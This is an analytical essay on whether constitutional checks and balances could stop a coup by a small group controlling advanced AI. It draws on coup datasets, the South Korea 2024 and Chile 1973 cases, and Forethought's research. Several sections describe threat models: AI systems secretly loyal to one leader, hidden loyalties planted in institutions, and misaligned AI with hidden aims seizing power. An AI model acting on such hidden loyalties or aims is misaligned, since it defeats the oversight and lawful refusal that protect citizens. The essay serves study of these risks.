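# Can checks and balances prevent a coup when a small group controls advanced AI?

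## What counts as a coup, and what the question asks

A coup is a sudden, illegal seizure of state power by people inside or close to the state, using force or the threat of it. Coups are very rare in established democracies, those that have lasted for decades. Their checks and balances divide state power among bodies that can each block or correct the others, and most of their soldiers and officials would refuse to help a plotter.

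Since 2024 several researchers have argued that advanced AI could remove the need for those soldiers and officials, and that checks and balances might then fail. "Advanced AI" in this debate means AI that surpasses top human experts in fields that matter for seizing power, such as strategy, cyber offence and weapons design. The question is whether parliaments, courts and other bodies that restrain a government could still stop a seizure of power if a small group controlled such AI.

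### Coups, executive coups and backsliding

Guinea-Bissau had a classic coup on 26 November 2025. Soldiers took power and stopped the announcement of the presidential and legislative election results. General Horta N'tam became head of state and promised new elections after a one-year transition. A year later, according to allAfrica's *Guinée Bissau* (2026), the military was still in power and had repressed political parties instead of holding the vote.

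Political scientists who count coups use a narrower definition. *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) counts illegal and overt attempts by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive, and treats an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. This definition leaves out presidents who overthrow the rest of the government, and the paper excludes 52 such cases. It also leaves out mercenaries and foreign armies, because the plotters have to belong to the state. That requirement helps distinguish coups from invasions and civil wars, but it would also exclude the head of an AI company, however many government systems the company ran. A definition suited to the AI question therefore has to include people "close to" the state as well.

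In an executive coup, also called a self-coup, a leader already in office seizes power by illegally removing the limits on that office. One failed in South Korea on the night of 3 December 2024. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television, and heavily armed soldiers and police blockaded the National Assembly. Lawmakers broke through and voted to repeal the measure, and the cabinet lifted it within hours. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that a criminal court later gave him a life sentence for rebellion, which he has appealed.

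Backsliding is slower. An elected government removes democratic limits step by step, often by legal means. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) describes how Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government in Turkey won a 2010 referendum that let the president name fourteen of the seventeen Constitutional Court judges. A 2014 law then gave the justice minister power over the council that governs judges, and within six months more than three thousand sitting judges had lost their posts. Elected officials with a strong mandate made all of these changes.

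Scholars disagree about how to separate coups from backsliding. Bermeo counts coups as a form of backsliding and calls the Turkish pattern "executive aggrandizement". Haggard and Kaufman, in *Backsliding*, use the word only for gradual erosion by elected governments and treat coups and self-coups separately. Their usage is more helpful here because a defence against a sudden illegal move may do nothing against a slow legal one. Some cases are still hard to classify. Goldsmith (2024), in *Power Grabs from the Top*, lists 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022 but says researchers cannot agree on where and when self-coups have happened. Disputed cases also occur in established democracies. *It Was an Attempted Auto-Coup*, from the Cline Center at the University of Illinois, classifies the storming of the US Capitol on 6 January 2021 as both an attempted self-coup and an attempted coup by dissidents.

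### Who might try it with AI

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest statement of the argument. It lists the likely plotters as heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the organisations that build the most capable AI.

Heads of state, senior officers and leaders of AI companies would start a coup with different advantages. A head of state already has legal authority and, in many countries, formal command of the armed forces, but in an established democracy lacks an army willing to break the law. Senior officers have the troops, but after taking power they need a whole society to keep working for them. In episode 46 of the podcast AXRP in August 2025, Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that handed power back because discontent had spread so widely. The leader of an AI company has neither troops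 nor authority, but would have the AI systems and might be able to shape them before ministries and armies install them.

AI could help these people by replacing soldiers and officials with systems loyal to one leader, by carrying hidden loyalties into institutions, or by giving a few people sole access to the strongest capabilities.

### Formal checks and practical checks

Two kinds of protection can obstruct a coup. The first is formal checks, which are written into constitutions and statutes. A legislature can vote a measure down or refuse to fund it, a court can strike it down, and voters can remove the government at the next election. Haggard and Kaufman also include ombudsmen, central banks, anti-corruption agencies and whistleblower laws.

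Practical checks, which no law sets out, exist because orders take effect only when people carry them out, and people can stall, leak, resign or refuse. Forethought points out that even dictators rely on others, because armies need personnel, governments need civil servants and economies need workers. This dependence also limits what a leader dares to ask for. Davidson observed on AXRP that leaders who are centralising power need justifications that supporters can rally behind, which makes it hard to grab power too brazenly.

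Yoon's failed attempt lasted only a few hours, but it shows how many people a coup can involve. A Seoul court sentenced five former commanders to between nine and eighteen years for sending troops to the National Assembly and the National Election Commission and for organising teams to arrest politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (2026). Those commanders needed soldiers and police on the ground. In a separate case, judges convicted Yoon, the former defence minister and the former head of military counterintelligence over drones sent into Pyongyang, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026). Prosecutors said the drones were meant to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. Weeks after the impeachment, Yoon used the presidential security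 service to resist arrest.

The same night shows how the two kinds of check depend on each other. The Assembly's vote was a formal check, and it could not by itself make the armed men outside the building leave. It ended martial law because the cabinet acted on it and the troops withdrew. This dependence is even clearer when formal checks conflict. Carl Shulman, the researcher whose 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours opened much of this debate, pointed to constitutional crises in Latin America in which the president and the congress opposed each other and the supreme court backed one of them or was divided. The army then decided the outcome by picking a side.

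### The argument in four steps

The case for worry can be set out as three premises and a conclusion:

1. Seizing power over a state has needed many helpers.
2. Those helpers can refuse.
3. Advanced AI can replace them.
4. So formal checks may lose what enforces them.

"Many" is vague, because a coup depends on different groups of people in different ways. Davidson, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, told AXRP that the central task in a military coup is to persuade the armed forces that the coup has already succeeded. Soldiers don't want to shoot each other or end up on the losing side. A tenth of the army might therefore seize the key buildings and the radio station, announce victory, and win over the rest, even if most of them preferred the old government, because none of them can tell what the others think. On this account, a coup needs a fairly small number of people who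 act and a very large number who fail to resist. It also needs enough people to keep the country running afterwards. AI would have to replace only the groups that a plotter can't do without.

People differ in whether they refuse to take part in a coup. Davidson describes American military personnel as strongly opposed to breaking the law and confident that their colleagues feel the same. But according to the court's findings, the five South Korean commanders complied. It is therefore unclear how reliably people refuse, and how often refusal, rather than bad planning or luck, has stopped an attempt.

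The premise about replacement contains two separate claims: that AI can do the helpers' work, and that it will obey the plotter while doing it. The first could be true without the second, since a robot soldier trained to reject unlawful orders would do a human soldier's job but could still refuse to join a coup. Forethought expects real pressure to build systems that way, but fears it will not be enough, because leaders can use their legitimate authority to demand obedience and a war or other emergency could rush systems into service. Davidson suggested that a plotter would need only 10% of military AI systems to be secretly loyal to them, if the other 90% did nothing in a constitutional crisis. The open questions are whether armies and ministries would install AI to do this work, how many systems they would install, and whose orders those systems would put first.

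The conclusion is tentative. A court's ruling can't stop a coup if nobody enforces it, but legislatures and courts can also act early, through budgets, procurement and law, while a would-be plotter still depends on people. It is uncertain whether they would act in time, and whether new arrangements could replace human refusal as a safeguard. Examples include AI that rejects illegal orders, or a rule that a system acts only when several independent parties approve.

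### Where the argument came from, and the AI it assumes

In an interview for 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked Shulman how the United States or Britain might stop a government from using powerful new AI to entrench itself. Shulman replied that democracies hold together because rival factions expect to do better by keeping to the rules than by breaking them. One reason is that the losers of an election do not expect the winners to treat them horribly. Shulman said AI disrupts this because it can suddenly replace many of the people whose loyalties had protected the system. Shulman proposed building something like civilian control of the military into AI systems, auditing them, and requiring very broad agreement before anyone could set or change their rules. Shulman thought so few people discussed the problem because it did not really apply to the AI of the time.

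Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar published their report in April 2025 and thanked Shulman, among others, for reading it. The podcast exchange had been mainly about governments and their security forces. The report gave equal attention to company leaders, worked through scenarios for each kind of plotter, and proposed defences for developers and governments to adopt. Its boldest claim is that one person might carry out a coup with no human support.

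Forethought acknowledges that this claim rests on very strong assumptions about AI. The systems would beat top human experts at weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence. They would also do physical work through robots that could completely replace soldiers and manual labourers. The claim depends as much on the number and speed of these systems as on their skill. Forethought estimates that if AI systems matched the human brain's computational efficiency by 2030, companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies around the clock, each doing a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. It also cites a rough estimate that the running costs of robots could fall from about $18 an hour to under $1 once production scales up. The AI of early 2025 fell far short of all this. Forethought noted broad disagreement about when such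 systems might arrive, though many researchers and industry leaders thought it plausible within five or ten years.

As of December 2026, AI has some of the capabilities on this list. AI agents, alone or in large teams, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies, do a growing share of the research there, and can break into real computer systems. But no country has an army of robots that can fight and maintain itself without people, and there is little evidence that AI is better than the best humans at political manoeuvre or running a ministry. AI has gone much further in replacing programmers than in replacing infantry. If that continues, the leaders of an AI company could have few human colleagues in a position to object well before any general is in the same situation.

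### Why well-aligned AI does not remove the danger

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Much of the worry about advanced AI is that alignment will fail and a system will act on goals nobody wanted it to have. Solving alignment would not necessarily prevent a coup, because the developers could intend one.

Solving alignment would not prevent a coup, because the person whose goals the AI faithfully pursues may be the plotter. Forethought argues that the danger exists whether alignment succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, someone can align the AI to one person or a small group and use it to take power. If it fails and nobody notices, a plotter might stage a coup with AI that has hidden aims, and rule until the AI takes power itself. Only obviously misaligned AI offers some protection, since few people would rely on it for a coup. Research that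 makes AI more dependable for whoever controls it therefore also makes it more dependable for carrying out a coup.

One could reasonably define alignment as loyalty to the law or to the good of society, so that AI loyal to a plotter would not be properly aligned, but this doesn't settle who chooses what the system is loyal to or who can change that choice later. Shulman gave the example of a machine that refuses an order to overthrow democracy but does nothing to stop someone from illegally reprogramming it, which would make it useless. Shulman therefore called for both a solution to the technical problem and procedures that give many different factions a say in the machines' motives.

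## How constitutional government stops coups today

A constitution can state exactly what each branch of government may do and still leave open who will stop a branch that does more. James Madison took up this problem in *The Federalist 48* (February 1788), one of the newspaper essays urging Americans to ratify the proposed US Constitution. He called written boundaries "parchment barriers" and thought most of the American states had relied on them far too heavily.

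The evidence came from two of those states. Virginia's constitution declared the three branches separate, but judges and the executive depended on the legislature for their pay, and some for their posts. Thomas Jefferson, a former governor, reported that the legislature often decided disputes that belonged in court and was getting into the habit of directing the executive. In Pennsylvania, an official council of review found that the legislature had violated the right to jury trial and changed judges' salaries that the constitution had fixed.

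Madison feared legislatures more than executives. He reasoned that a legislature's powers are broad and loosely defined, so it can hide an encroachment inside ordinary lawmaking, while an executive's powers are narrow, so overstepping them would be obvious at once. His ranking is less convincing now that executives command standing armies and enormous bureaucracies. His point about visibility holds up better, because people find it easier to resist a clear breach of the rules than a doubtful one.

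In *The Federalist 51*, Madison argued that each branch needs the constitutional means to resist the others, and that its members need a personal motive to use them. The members of one branch should therefore have as little say as possible over who serves in another and what they earn. Legislators who defend the legislature then also defend their own standing. As Madison put it, "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." Federalism adds a second safeguard, because the national and state governments watch each other. Madison still regarded dependence on the people as the main control on government and called the rest "auxiliary precautions".

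Checks and balances are weakest where they rely on legislators' motive to resist the president. A legislator whose career depends on the president's party may gain more by helping the president than by protecting the legislature. Legislators can also run out of ways to resist, since a second vote adds little if the president ignored the first. The legislature then depends on military commanders having a reason to obey it.

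### Why losers and rulers obey

Przeworski, in *Minimalist Conception of Democracy* (1999), argues that both the losers and the winners of elections obey the rules out of self-interest. The losers would often do better in the short run by rebelling, but they accept defeat if they have a good enough chance of winning later. The winners would like to stay in office for good, but they hold the next election because they expect violent resistance if they don't. Political scientists call such a democracy self-enforcing. Fearon, in *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (2006), points out that democracy has to be self-enforcing because no higher authority can make a country's ruler hold elections.

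Fearon gives a small formal version of the argument. Two parties compete for power. One of them would win a violent struggle with probability *q* and wins elections with probability *p*. Fighting destroys a share *α* of everything there is to divide, and the victor rules permanently. The party will accept elections if *p* is at least (1−*α*)*q*, its chance of victory multiplied by what the fighting leaves over. Its rival makes the same calculation, and both accept elections only if

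(1−*α*)*q* ≤ *p* ≤ (1−*α*)*q* + *α*.

If a party has a 90% chance of winning a fight, and fighting would destroy 30% of what is at stake, both sides will keep to elections as long as that party wins between 63% and 93% of them. If fighting would destroy only 5%, the range shrinks to between 85.5% and 90.5%. The width of the range always equals the share that fighting would destroy, so the damage a power struggle would do helps protect democracy. A faction that could take over quickly and with little damage has much less reason to accept elections it might lose.

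Przeworski adds that votes are a rough forecast of who would win a fight. If citizens are about equally strong, or equally well armed, the side with more votes probably has more fighters. The forecast fails once the ability to wage war becomes "professionalized and technical". Przeworski was writing about modern armies, but the point applies even more to an army that needs hardly any people. Votes would still show who objects and to what, but not whether they could do anything about it.

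Fearon objects that this theory doesn't explain elections, because parties that only need to take turns could toss a coin. In Fearon's model, a ruler falls only if enough citizens protest at the same time, and protesting is risky. Someone who expects nobody else to turn out stays at home, so a ruler can take everything and face no resistance, even if every citizen is worse off. Elections help because they happen at known times. If a ruler cancels one or rigs it blatantly, everyone sees it and knows that everyone else has seen it, so they can all protest together.

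Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, had already treated limits on rulers as a coordination problem among citizens. In Weingast's game, as Fearon describes it, two social groups agree to rebel together if the ruler violates the rights of either. Constitutional rules help even though nobody enforces them from above, because they mark in advance the point at which people should resist. A ruler who expects resistance at that point has a selfish reason to stop short of it.

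### How soldiers choose a side

On the night of a coup, it is mostly soldiers who have to coordinate. The leading study of how they do it is Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), the book behind Davidson's remarks about the radio station. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Singh rejects the views that a coup is a battle, which the stronger force wins, or a kind of election among officers, which the more popular side wins.

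If one regimental commander favors the plotters and another favors the government, both would still rather end up on the same side than have their troops shoot at each other. Their guesses about each other can therefore matter more than their politics, because both will join the coup if each expects the other to join, and both will stay loyal if each expects the other to stay loyal.

That is why the victory broadcast matters so much. After the failed Turkish coup of 2016, Singh said in On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook Military Coup Edition* that to be convincing, plotters should shut down the stations they are not using and have a general make the announcement in person, because viewers assume that nobody would take such a risk without expecting to win. Defenders can use broadcasts in the same way. In Spain in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform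 to oppose a coup, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating it.

Singh's evidence includes a dataset of every known military coup attempt from 1950 to 2000 and hundreds of hours of interviews about seven attempts in Ghana. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the Ghanaian officers said their political beliefs had little to do with the side they took. They chose the likely winner, out of self-interest and concern for their men. This helps explain why coups usually kill few people.

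The statistical support is weaker. In a review of *Seizing Power*, Mitchell Sutton (2016) observes that it rests on two patterns: coups succeed more often when the plotters hold high rank and when earlier coups in the same country succeeded. Singh explains the first pattern by arguing that generals are more believable when they say the army is with them. But generals also command more troops, so this pattern would fit the battle theory too.

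The gap between senior and junior plotters is large. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) lists 477 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Of these, 229 succeeded, meaning that the plotters held power for at least ten days.

| Who led the attempt | Attempts | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Officers inside the political elite, such as defence ministers, service chiefs and junta members | 191 | 76.4% |
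| All other officers, mostly of middle and lower rank | 286 | 29% |

Albrecht and colleagues sorted plotters by political position, which usually matches rank, but at least 49 of the attempts by outsiders involved a general. We also can't infer from the success rates how a randomly chosen general would fare. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* that plotters move as soon as their prospects justify the risk, so success rates mainly reflect how much risk they will accept. Junior officers may fail more often partly because they are willing to try at worse odds.

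Several cases fit Singh's theory poorly. In Turkey, the plotters captured the state broadcaster, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone. Crowds then surrounded the tanks, although Singh had concluded that street protest seldom stops a coup. A 1967 attempt in Ghana collapsed when loyal mid-level officers arrested the plotters, and The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* reasonably takes this as a sign that loyalty mattered more than messaging.

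Orbach himself objects that ideology limits what soldiers will believe. In July 1944 the German officers who tried to overthrow Hitler told their colleagues that the whole army had joined them. The claim stopped being credible once people learned that Hitler had survived, because everybody assumed that ordinary soldiers would not turn against him while he was alive. In Tokyo in 1936 a rebellion by junior officers was doomed once the emperor ordered the army to suppress it.

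This objection improves the theory more than it weakens it, and it helps explain why coups are so hard to carry out in established democracies. Whatever officers there think of the constitution, each assumes that most of the others would find a coup absurd. A plotter who announces that the army has changed sides has to overcome that assumption within hours. Some states make this harder by keeping several separate armed forces, so that no single commander can speak for all of them.

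### The arithmetic of refusal

Before plotters can announce anything they have to survive their own recruiting. Suppose a plot needs *N* helpers, each of whom refuses or reports it with probability *r*, and suppose that one refusal or report is enough to stop it. If the helpers decide independently, the plot escapes with probability

(1−*r*)^*N*.

With *r* at 2% and *N* at 500, the plot has about a 0.004% chance of escaping, or one in 24,000. Nobody in this example is especially brave, since each helper goes along 98% of the time. The protection comes from the number of people, so most of it would disappear if a plotter needed far fewer of them. The result is also very sensitive to *r*. If each helper had only a one-in-500 chance of refusing, the plot would escape 37% of the time.

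The model leaves out a lot. Plotters choose their helpers and tell many of them nothing, and soldiers who think they are on an exercise don't know there is a plot to report. One refusal may also fail to stop the coup if the plotters have another unit ready or if the report goes to someone involved in the plot.

The assumption that people decide independently is the most misleading one. If Singh is right, soldiers decide by watching each other. Suppose that in nine plots out of ten, each helper has about a 2.2% chance of refusing, and that in the tenth, everyone thinks the coup has already won and nobody refuses. The average refusal rate is still 2%, but plots now meet no refusals about 10% of the time, more than two thousand times as often as when helpers decide independently.

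Refusal can spread in the same way. Suppose that, among a hundred officers, the first will refuse an order whatever the others do, the second will refuse once one person has, the third once two have, and so on. The first refusal sets off all the rest. But if the second officer instead waits for two others to refuse, the first officer refuses alone. The sociologist Mark Granovetter used an example like this in 1978 to show how two nearly identical crowds can behave completely differently. So even an honest survey of officers' attitudes would be a poor guide to what an army will do during a coup.

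### South Korea, 3–4 December 2024

Yoon declared martial law on television at about 10:27 p.m., after a cabinet meeting of roughly five minutes. He accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the state and sympathising with North Korea. A decree in the name of the army chief of staff, General Park An-su, took effect at 11 p.m. It banned all political activity, including the Assembly's, and put the media under military control.

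Under the constitution, the president must lift martial law if a majority of all 300 lawmakers asks for it. That night, lawmakers therefore raced to assemble at least 151 votes before troops sent to the same building could stop them.

Police closed the gates, let lawmakers through for about half an hour, and closed them again around 11:37 p.m. The speaker, Woo Won-shik, climbed over a fence. Special forces helicopters landed shortly before midnight. Colonel Kim Moon-sang of the Capital Defense Command had delayed them by about forty minutes by withholding permission to enter the restricted airspace over Seoul. Kim later testified that the purpose of the flight was unclear. Around 12:30 a.m. soldiers broke windows and entered the main building, where parliamentary staff had piled furniture in the corridors.

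The main evidence for the most serious orders is testimony from the people who received them by telephone. Kwak Jong-geun, head of the Army Special Warfare Command, said Yoon called and told him to break down the doors and bring out the people inside before enough members had gathered to vote. Kwak had already sent in his troops but said he did not carry out this order. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun of the Capital Defense Command testified that his commander told him to drag out lawmakers, and that he told reinforcements to stop before reaching a bridge across the Han River. Hong Jang-won, deputy head of the intelligence service, said he ignored a request to help track down politicians for arrest. Yoon denied ordering anyone to remove or arrest lawmakers.

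At about 1 a.m. the Assembly voted 190 to 0 to end martial law. Eighteen of those votes came from Yoon's own party, whose other ninety members were absent. Troops began to leave the building soon afterwards. Yoon did not respond publicly until about 4:30 a.m., when he announced that martial law would end, and the cabinet approved the decision.

Removing Yoon took much longer. The first impeachment motion failed on 7 December because nearly all the ruling party's lawmakers boycotted the vote. The second passed a week later by 204 votes to 85. On 4 April 2025 the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office. It rejected his account of the orders and found that the Assembly could vote so quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their duties half-heartedly. Criminal convictions of Yoon and the commanders followed.

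Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* cites the night as a case in which commanders refused orders and probably prevented something worse. That is fair, but hardly anyone refused at the start. Commanders sent their troops, the troops went, and the police shut the gates. People resisted later, mostly by stalling, when the orders became more extreme and more plainly illegal. In the formula above, *r* is fixed, but in Seoul it seems to have risen from one order to the next.

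Bad planning also helped the coup fail. Yoon announced martial law before any troops had secured the Assembly, and the television stations stayed on the air. Millions of people watched lawmakers climb fences and soldiers hesitate, so the plotters never looked certain to win. Officers' delays gave the Assembly time to hold a vote that might not have happened otherwise. The vote gave every soldier in the building the same lawful reason to leave at the same moment, so each officer no longer had to decide alone how long to keep stalling.

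### Chile, 1973

Chile's armed forces overthrew President Salvador Allende on 11 September 1973. The country had been under elected governments since 1932, and it had an independent congress and courts and an army with a reputation for staying out of politics. In 1970, the army's commander-in-chief, General René Schneider, had said publicly that the military would respect the constitutional outcome of that year's election. Officers and civilians who wanted to keep Allende from taking office tried to kidnap Schneider that October and killed him in the attempt.

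Schneider's successor, Carlos Prats, took the same view of the army's role. When a tank regiment rebelled in June 1973, Prats went into the streets to confront it, and the revolt collapsed within hours. But by then the branches of government had turned against each other. The Supreme Court accused the government of ignoring its rulings. On 22 August the Chamber of Deputies resolved by 81 votes to 47 that Allende's government had broken the constitution, and it addressed the resolution to both the president and the armed forces. Whereas lawmakers in Seoul gave soldiers a lawful reason to go home, this resolution gave officers who already wanted a coup a reason to think it legitimate.

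Prats resigned the next day, after fellow generals had withdrawn their support and their wives had protested outside his house. Two other generals who opposed a coup left with him. In the navy, sailors who tried to warn politicians about their officers' plans were arrested, and interrogators tortured some of them. The formula depends on helpers doing what these sailors did, but their warnings failed because the officers they reported had power over them.

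Allende had appointed Augusto Pinochet to replace Prats, believing he was loyal, but Pinochet joined the plot about two days before the coup. On the morning of the coup, Admiral José Toribio Merino pushed aside the navy's lawful commander, and plotters took over the leadership of the national police in a similar way. They silenced most of the pro-government radio stations and broadcast a demand for Allende's resignation in the name of the army, navy, air force and police. An officer who heard the broadcast had little reason to expect that anyone else would resist. Air force jets bombed the presidential palace around midday, and Allende died inside. The president of the Supreme Court publicly welcomed the new government, the junta dissolved Congress within weeks, and Pinochet stayed in power until 1990.

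## How often coups and power seizures happen

Powell and Thyne's dataset, published in 2011 and still updated, lists 245 successful coups since 1950, including the overthrow of Allende. Hardly any of the others took place in rich countries that had been democratic for decades. That is reassuring for such countries, but it leaves researchers with almost no cases from which to estimate the risk there. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, puts the yearly risk of democracy breaking down in the United States between one in 167 and one in five million, depending on the definition of democracy.

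### What the datasets count

Powell and Thyne count 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, of which 49.7% succeeded. Africa had 169 of them, the Americas 145, the Middle East 72, Asia 59 and Europe 12. Powell and Thyne started with fourteen earlier lists and rejected more than 800 of the events on them. Some of these events did not appear in news archives, and others were rebellions, or plots that never led to open action. They exclude plots because governments often invent them to justify repression.

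*Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a doctoral thesis by Zhu, gives a later total of 491 coup attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded. The data cover just over 12,000 country-years (one country observed for one year), so there were about four attempts per hundred country-years. The number of attempts and their outcomes vary widely by country. Bolivia had 23 attempts, and Venezuela had 13, all of which failed.

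Leaving out plots matters for the argument about helpers, because a plot that an officer reports before anyone moves never enters the dataset. The 50% success rate therefore describes only plotters who recruited helpers without being stopped. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project* does include conspiracies. It lists 1,161 events between 1945 and early 2026, made up of 472 successful coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies. Plotters succeeded in 54% of open attempts, but in only 41% of cases when conspiracies are included. The true share must be lower still, because plots that their members quietly abandon go unrecorded.

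Powell and Thyne leave out self-coups, so Zhu built a separate dataset of "autocoups", in which a leader refuses to hand over power at the end of a mandated term. This definition is narrower than that of an executive coup because it excludes a president who shuts down parliament but doesn't overstay. That may help explain why Zhu's total is lower than Goldsmith's 147 self-coups.

| What the dataset counts | Period | Events | Share that succeeded |
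|---|---|---|---|
| Open attempts by insiders to unseat a leader | 1950–2010 | 457 | 49.7% |
| The same, updated | 1950–2024 | 491 | 49.9% |
| Successful coups, failed attempts and conspiracies | 1945–early 2026 | 1,161 | 41% |
| Leaders who try to stay beyond their term | 1945–2024 | 110 | 79% |

The 79% in the last row fits the idea that seizing power is easier for someone already in power. Zhu also finds that these leaders stay in power longer than those who arrive through a coup. But some of the gap in success rates is probably because failed coups are more likely to be recorded. They usually involve troops on the street, whereas a president who proposes a third term and then drops the idea may never enter a dataset.

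### The trend since the 1960s

Coups peaked in the mid-1960s, with twelve successes in 1963 and twelve in 1966. There were still around a dozen attempts a year in the 1970s, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *Are Military Coups Going Out of Style?* After a smaller rise in the early 1990s, the numbers fell considerably. The difference between Powell and Thyne's total through 2010 and Zhu's total fourteen years later is 34 attempts, or 2.4 a year, compared with an average of 7.5 a year between 1950 and 2010. The Institute for Advanced Study's essay uses a broader count and finds four or five a year after 2010, still far below the level of the 1970s.

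GZERO Media's *Coups ain't what they used to be* attributes the decline partly to the end of the Cold War, which left the superpowers less interested in backing military takeovers. It adds that coup attempts now succeed less often, but Powell and Thyne's figures don't support this. Of the 18 attempts between 2003 and 2010, 12 succeeded, as did 18 of the 34 that followed.

Most recent coups have been in Africa, where eleven countries have had military takeovers since 2020, according to ADF Magazine. Late in 2025, soldiers overthrew the governments of Guinea-Bissau and Madagascar, and an attempt in Benin failed after regional forces and the Nigerian air force intervened. Powell and Thyne have provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026. These four events would bring Powell and Thyne's total to about 495, but the two have announced substantial revisions, so the figure may soon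 change.

### Which countries are at risk

Zhu notes that researchers have proposed about a hundred causes of coups and still don't agree on the main ones. Past coups are among the more likely causes. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026) says that coups rarely deliver what their leaders promise and tend to lead to more coups.

In Niger, for example, General Abdourahamane Tchiani took power in 2023, saying that the elected government had failed to contain jihadist insurgents. The insurgency then got worse. The soldiers who tried to overthrow Tchiani in August 2026 included frontline troops from the south-west, where the army has suffered some of its heaviest losses, according to allAfrica's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026). A junta depends on its army as much as the government it replaced did, and its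 own coup has shown soldiers that they can overthrow a failing government.

Coup attempts are also more common in poor countries. The Institute for Advanced Study's essay counts 29 attempts since 2010, 22 of them in countries in the bottom tier of the United Nations' Human Development Index. Thailand is an exception, with around twenty coups since 1932 despite decades of fast growth. The essay's explanation is that Thailand mixes democratic and authoritarian politics, and that such regimes are especially prone to coups. Among authoritarian governments, Zhu finds that military regimes and those built around one person are much more vulnerable than those run by a dominant party.

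The most detailed evidence on democracies comes from Treisman, who uses several ratings that define democracy differently. Polity scores countries from −10 to +10 and counts those with 6 or more as democracies. Freedom House, an NGO, sorts countries into free, partly free and not free. Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) relies on country experts, and the Lexical Index records whether a country holds competitive elections in which virtually all adults can vote.

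Treisman fitted survival models, which estimate how a democracy's yearly risk of failure varies with the country's characteristics. On these four ratings, doubling average income is associated with a 20% to 35% lower risk. The risk is also lower in countries with longer experience of democracy. Countries with an earlier breakdown have roughly four times the risk in the Polity data and three times in V-Dem's, but there is little difference in the other two. Presidential systems, which some scholars consider more dangerous than parliamentary ones, did not fail significantly more often.

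The way democracies end has also changed. In the Polity data, which go back to the early 1800s, coups account for 44% of breakdowns and incumbents who dismantled democracy for 49%. In the Freedom House data, which start in 1972, coups account for 23% and incumbents for 76%. Treisman attributes the change to a steep fall in coups, since incumbents are not dismantling democracy unusually often. Still, the past record suggests that a sitting leader is more likely than the military to end a democracy today.

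### Rich and old democracies

Excluding foreign occupations, Treisman finds that no democracy has broken down with an average income above about $26,000 or after lasting more than 52 years. The richest to fail was Hungary, which lost its democratic status in two of the ratings in 2018, and the oldest was Greece in 1915. In 2018, the United States had an average income of $55,000 and, in the Polity data, had been a democracy for 218 years.

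The models estimate a very low risk for the United States. Its yearly chance of falling below the democratic threshold is 0.04% on Polity, 0.07% on V-Dem and 0.00002% on the Lexical Index, and its chance of losing Freedom House's "free" status is 0.6%. On the Polity measure, Germany in 1932 was 115 times more likely to fail than the United States in 2018. Chile in 1972, the year before its coup, was 234 times more likely to fail, though its risk was still only 11%. The American economy would have to shrink by about 62% in a year for the country's risk to match Chile's.

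Treisman warns against taking the exact numbers too seriously, and the highest of the four is 30,000 times the lowest. Part of that gap is real, since slipping from "free" to "partly free" is a much smaller fall than ceasing to hold competitive elections. But a gap that large also suggests that the estimates are guesses, because the data contain no failures in this kind of country.

Polity then classified the United States as no longer a democracy in 2020. Treisman rejects the decision as inconsistent with Polity's own criteria. If Polity was right, though, an event with a modeled chance of one in 2,500 per year happened within two years.

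Other political scientists were just as confident. Przeworski put the chance that either side would refuse to respect the result of an American election at one in 1.8 million. The 2020 Skeptonomics blog post *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US* replied that nobody can measure a probability that small from a hundred or so democracies. In the dataset it used, new democracies had about a 25% chance of becoming dictatorships within ten years. Democracies more than 50 years old had no failures in 1,076 democracy-years, where a democracy-year is one year of democracy in one country.

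### How much a clean record can prove

A record of no failures can't show that the risk is zero, but it can show how high the risk could plausibly be. Take fifty years as the cut-off for an established democracy, and suppose that each one has the same probability *p* of breaking down in any year, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no breakdowns in *n* democracy-years is then

(1−*p*)^*n*.

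If *p* were large, such a clean record would be a remarkable piece of luck. The usual convention is to stop believing in a value of *p* once it would produce a record this clean less than 5% of the time. The highest value that survives satisfies

(1−*p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *np* ≈ 3, so the upper bound is about 3/*n* a year, or 0.28% for *n* = 1,076. At that rate, the chance of at least one breakdown in thirty years is 1 − (1 − 0.0028)^30, or about 8%. Skeptonomics gives a slightly higher yearly bound of 0.34% because its test allows a 2.5% probability of a result due to luck, instead of 5%.

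The 8% is an upper bound, and the best single guess is lower. Skeptonomics uses the rule of succession, which says that if something has not happened in *n* tries, the chance of it happening on the next try is 1/(*n*+2). That comes to 0.09% a year, or 2.7% over thirty years.

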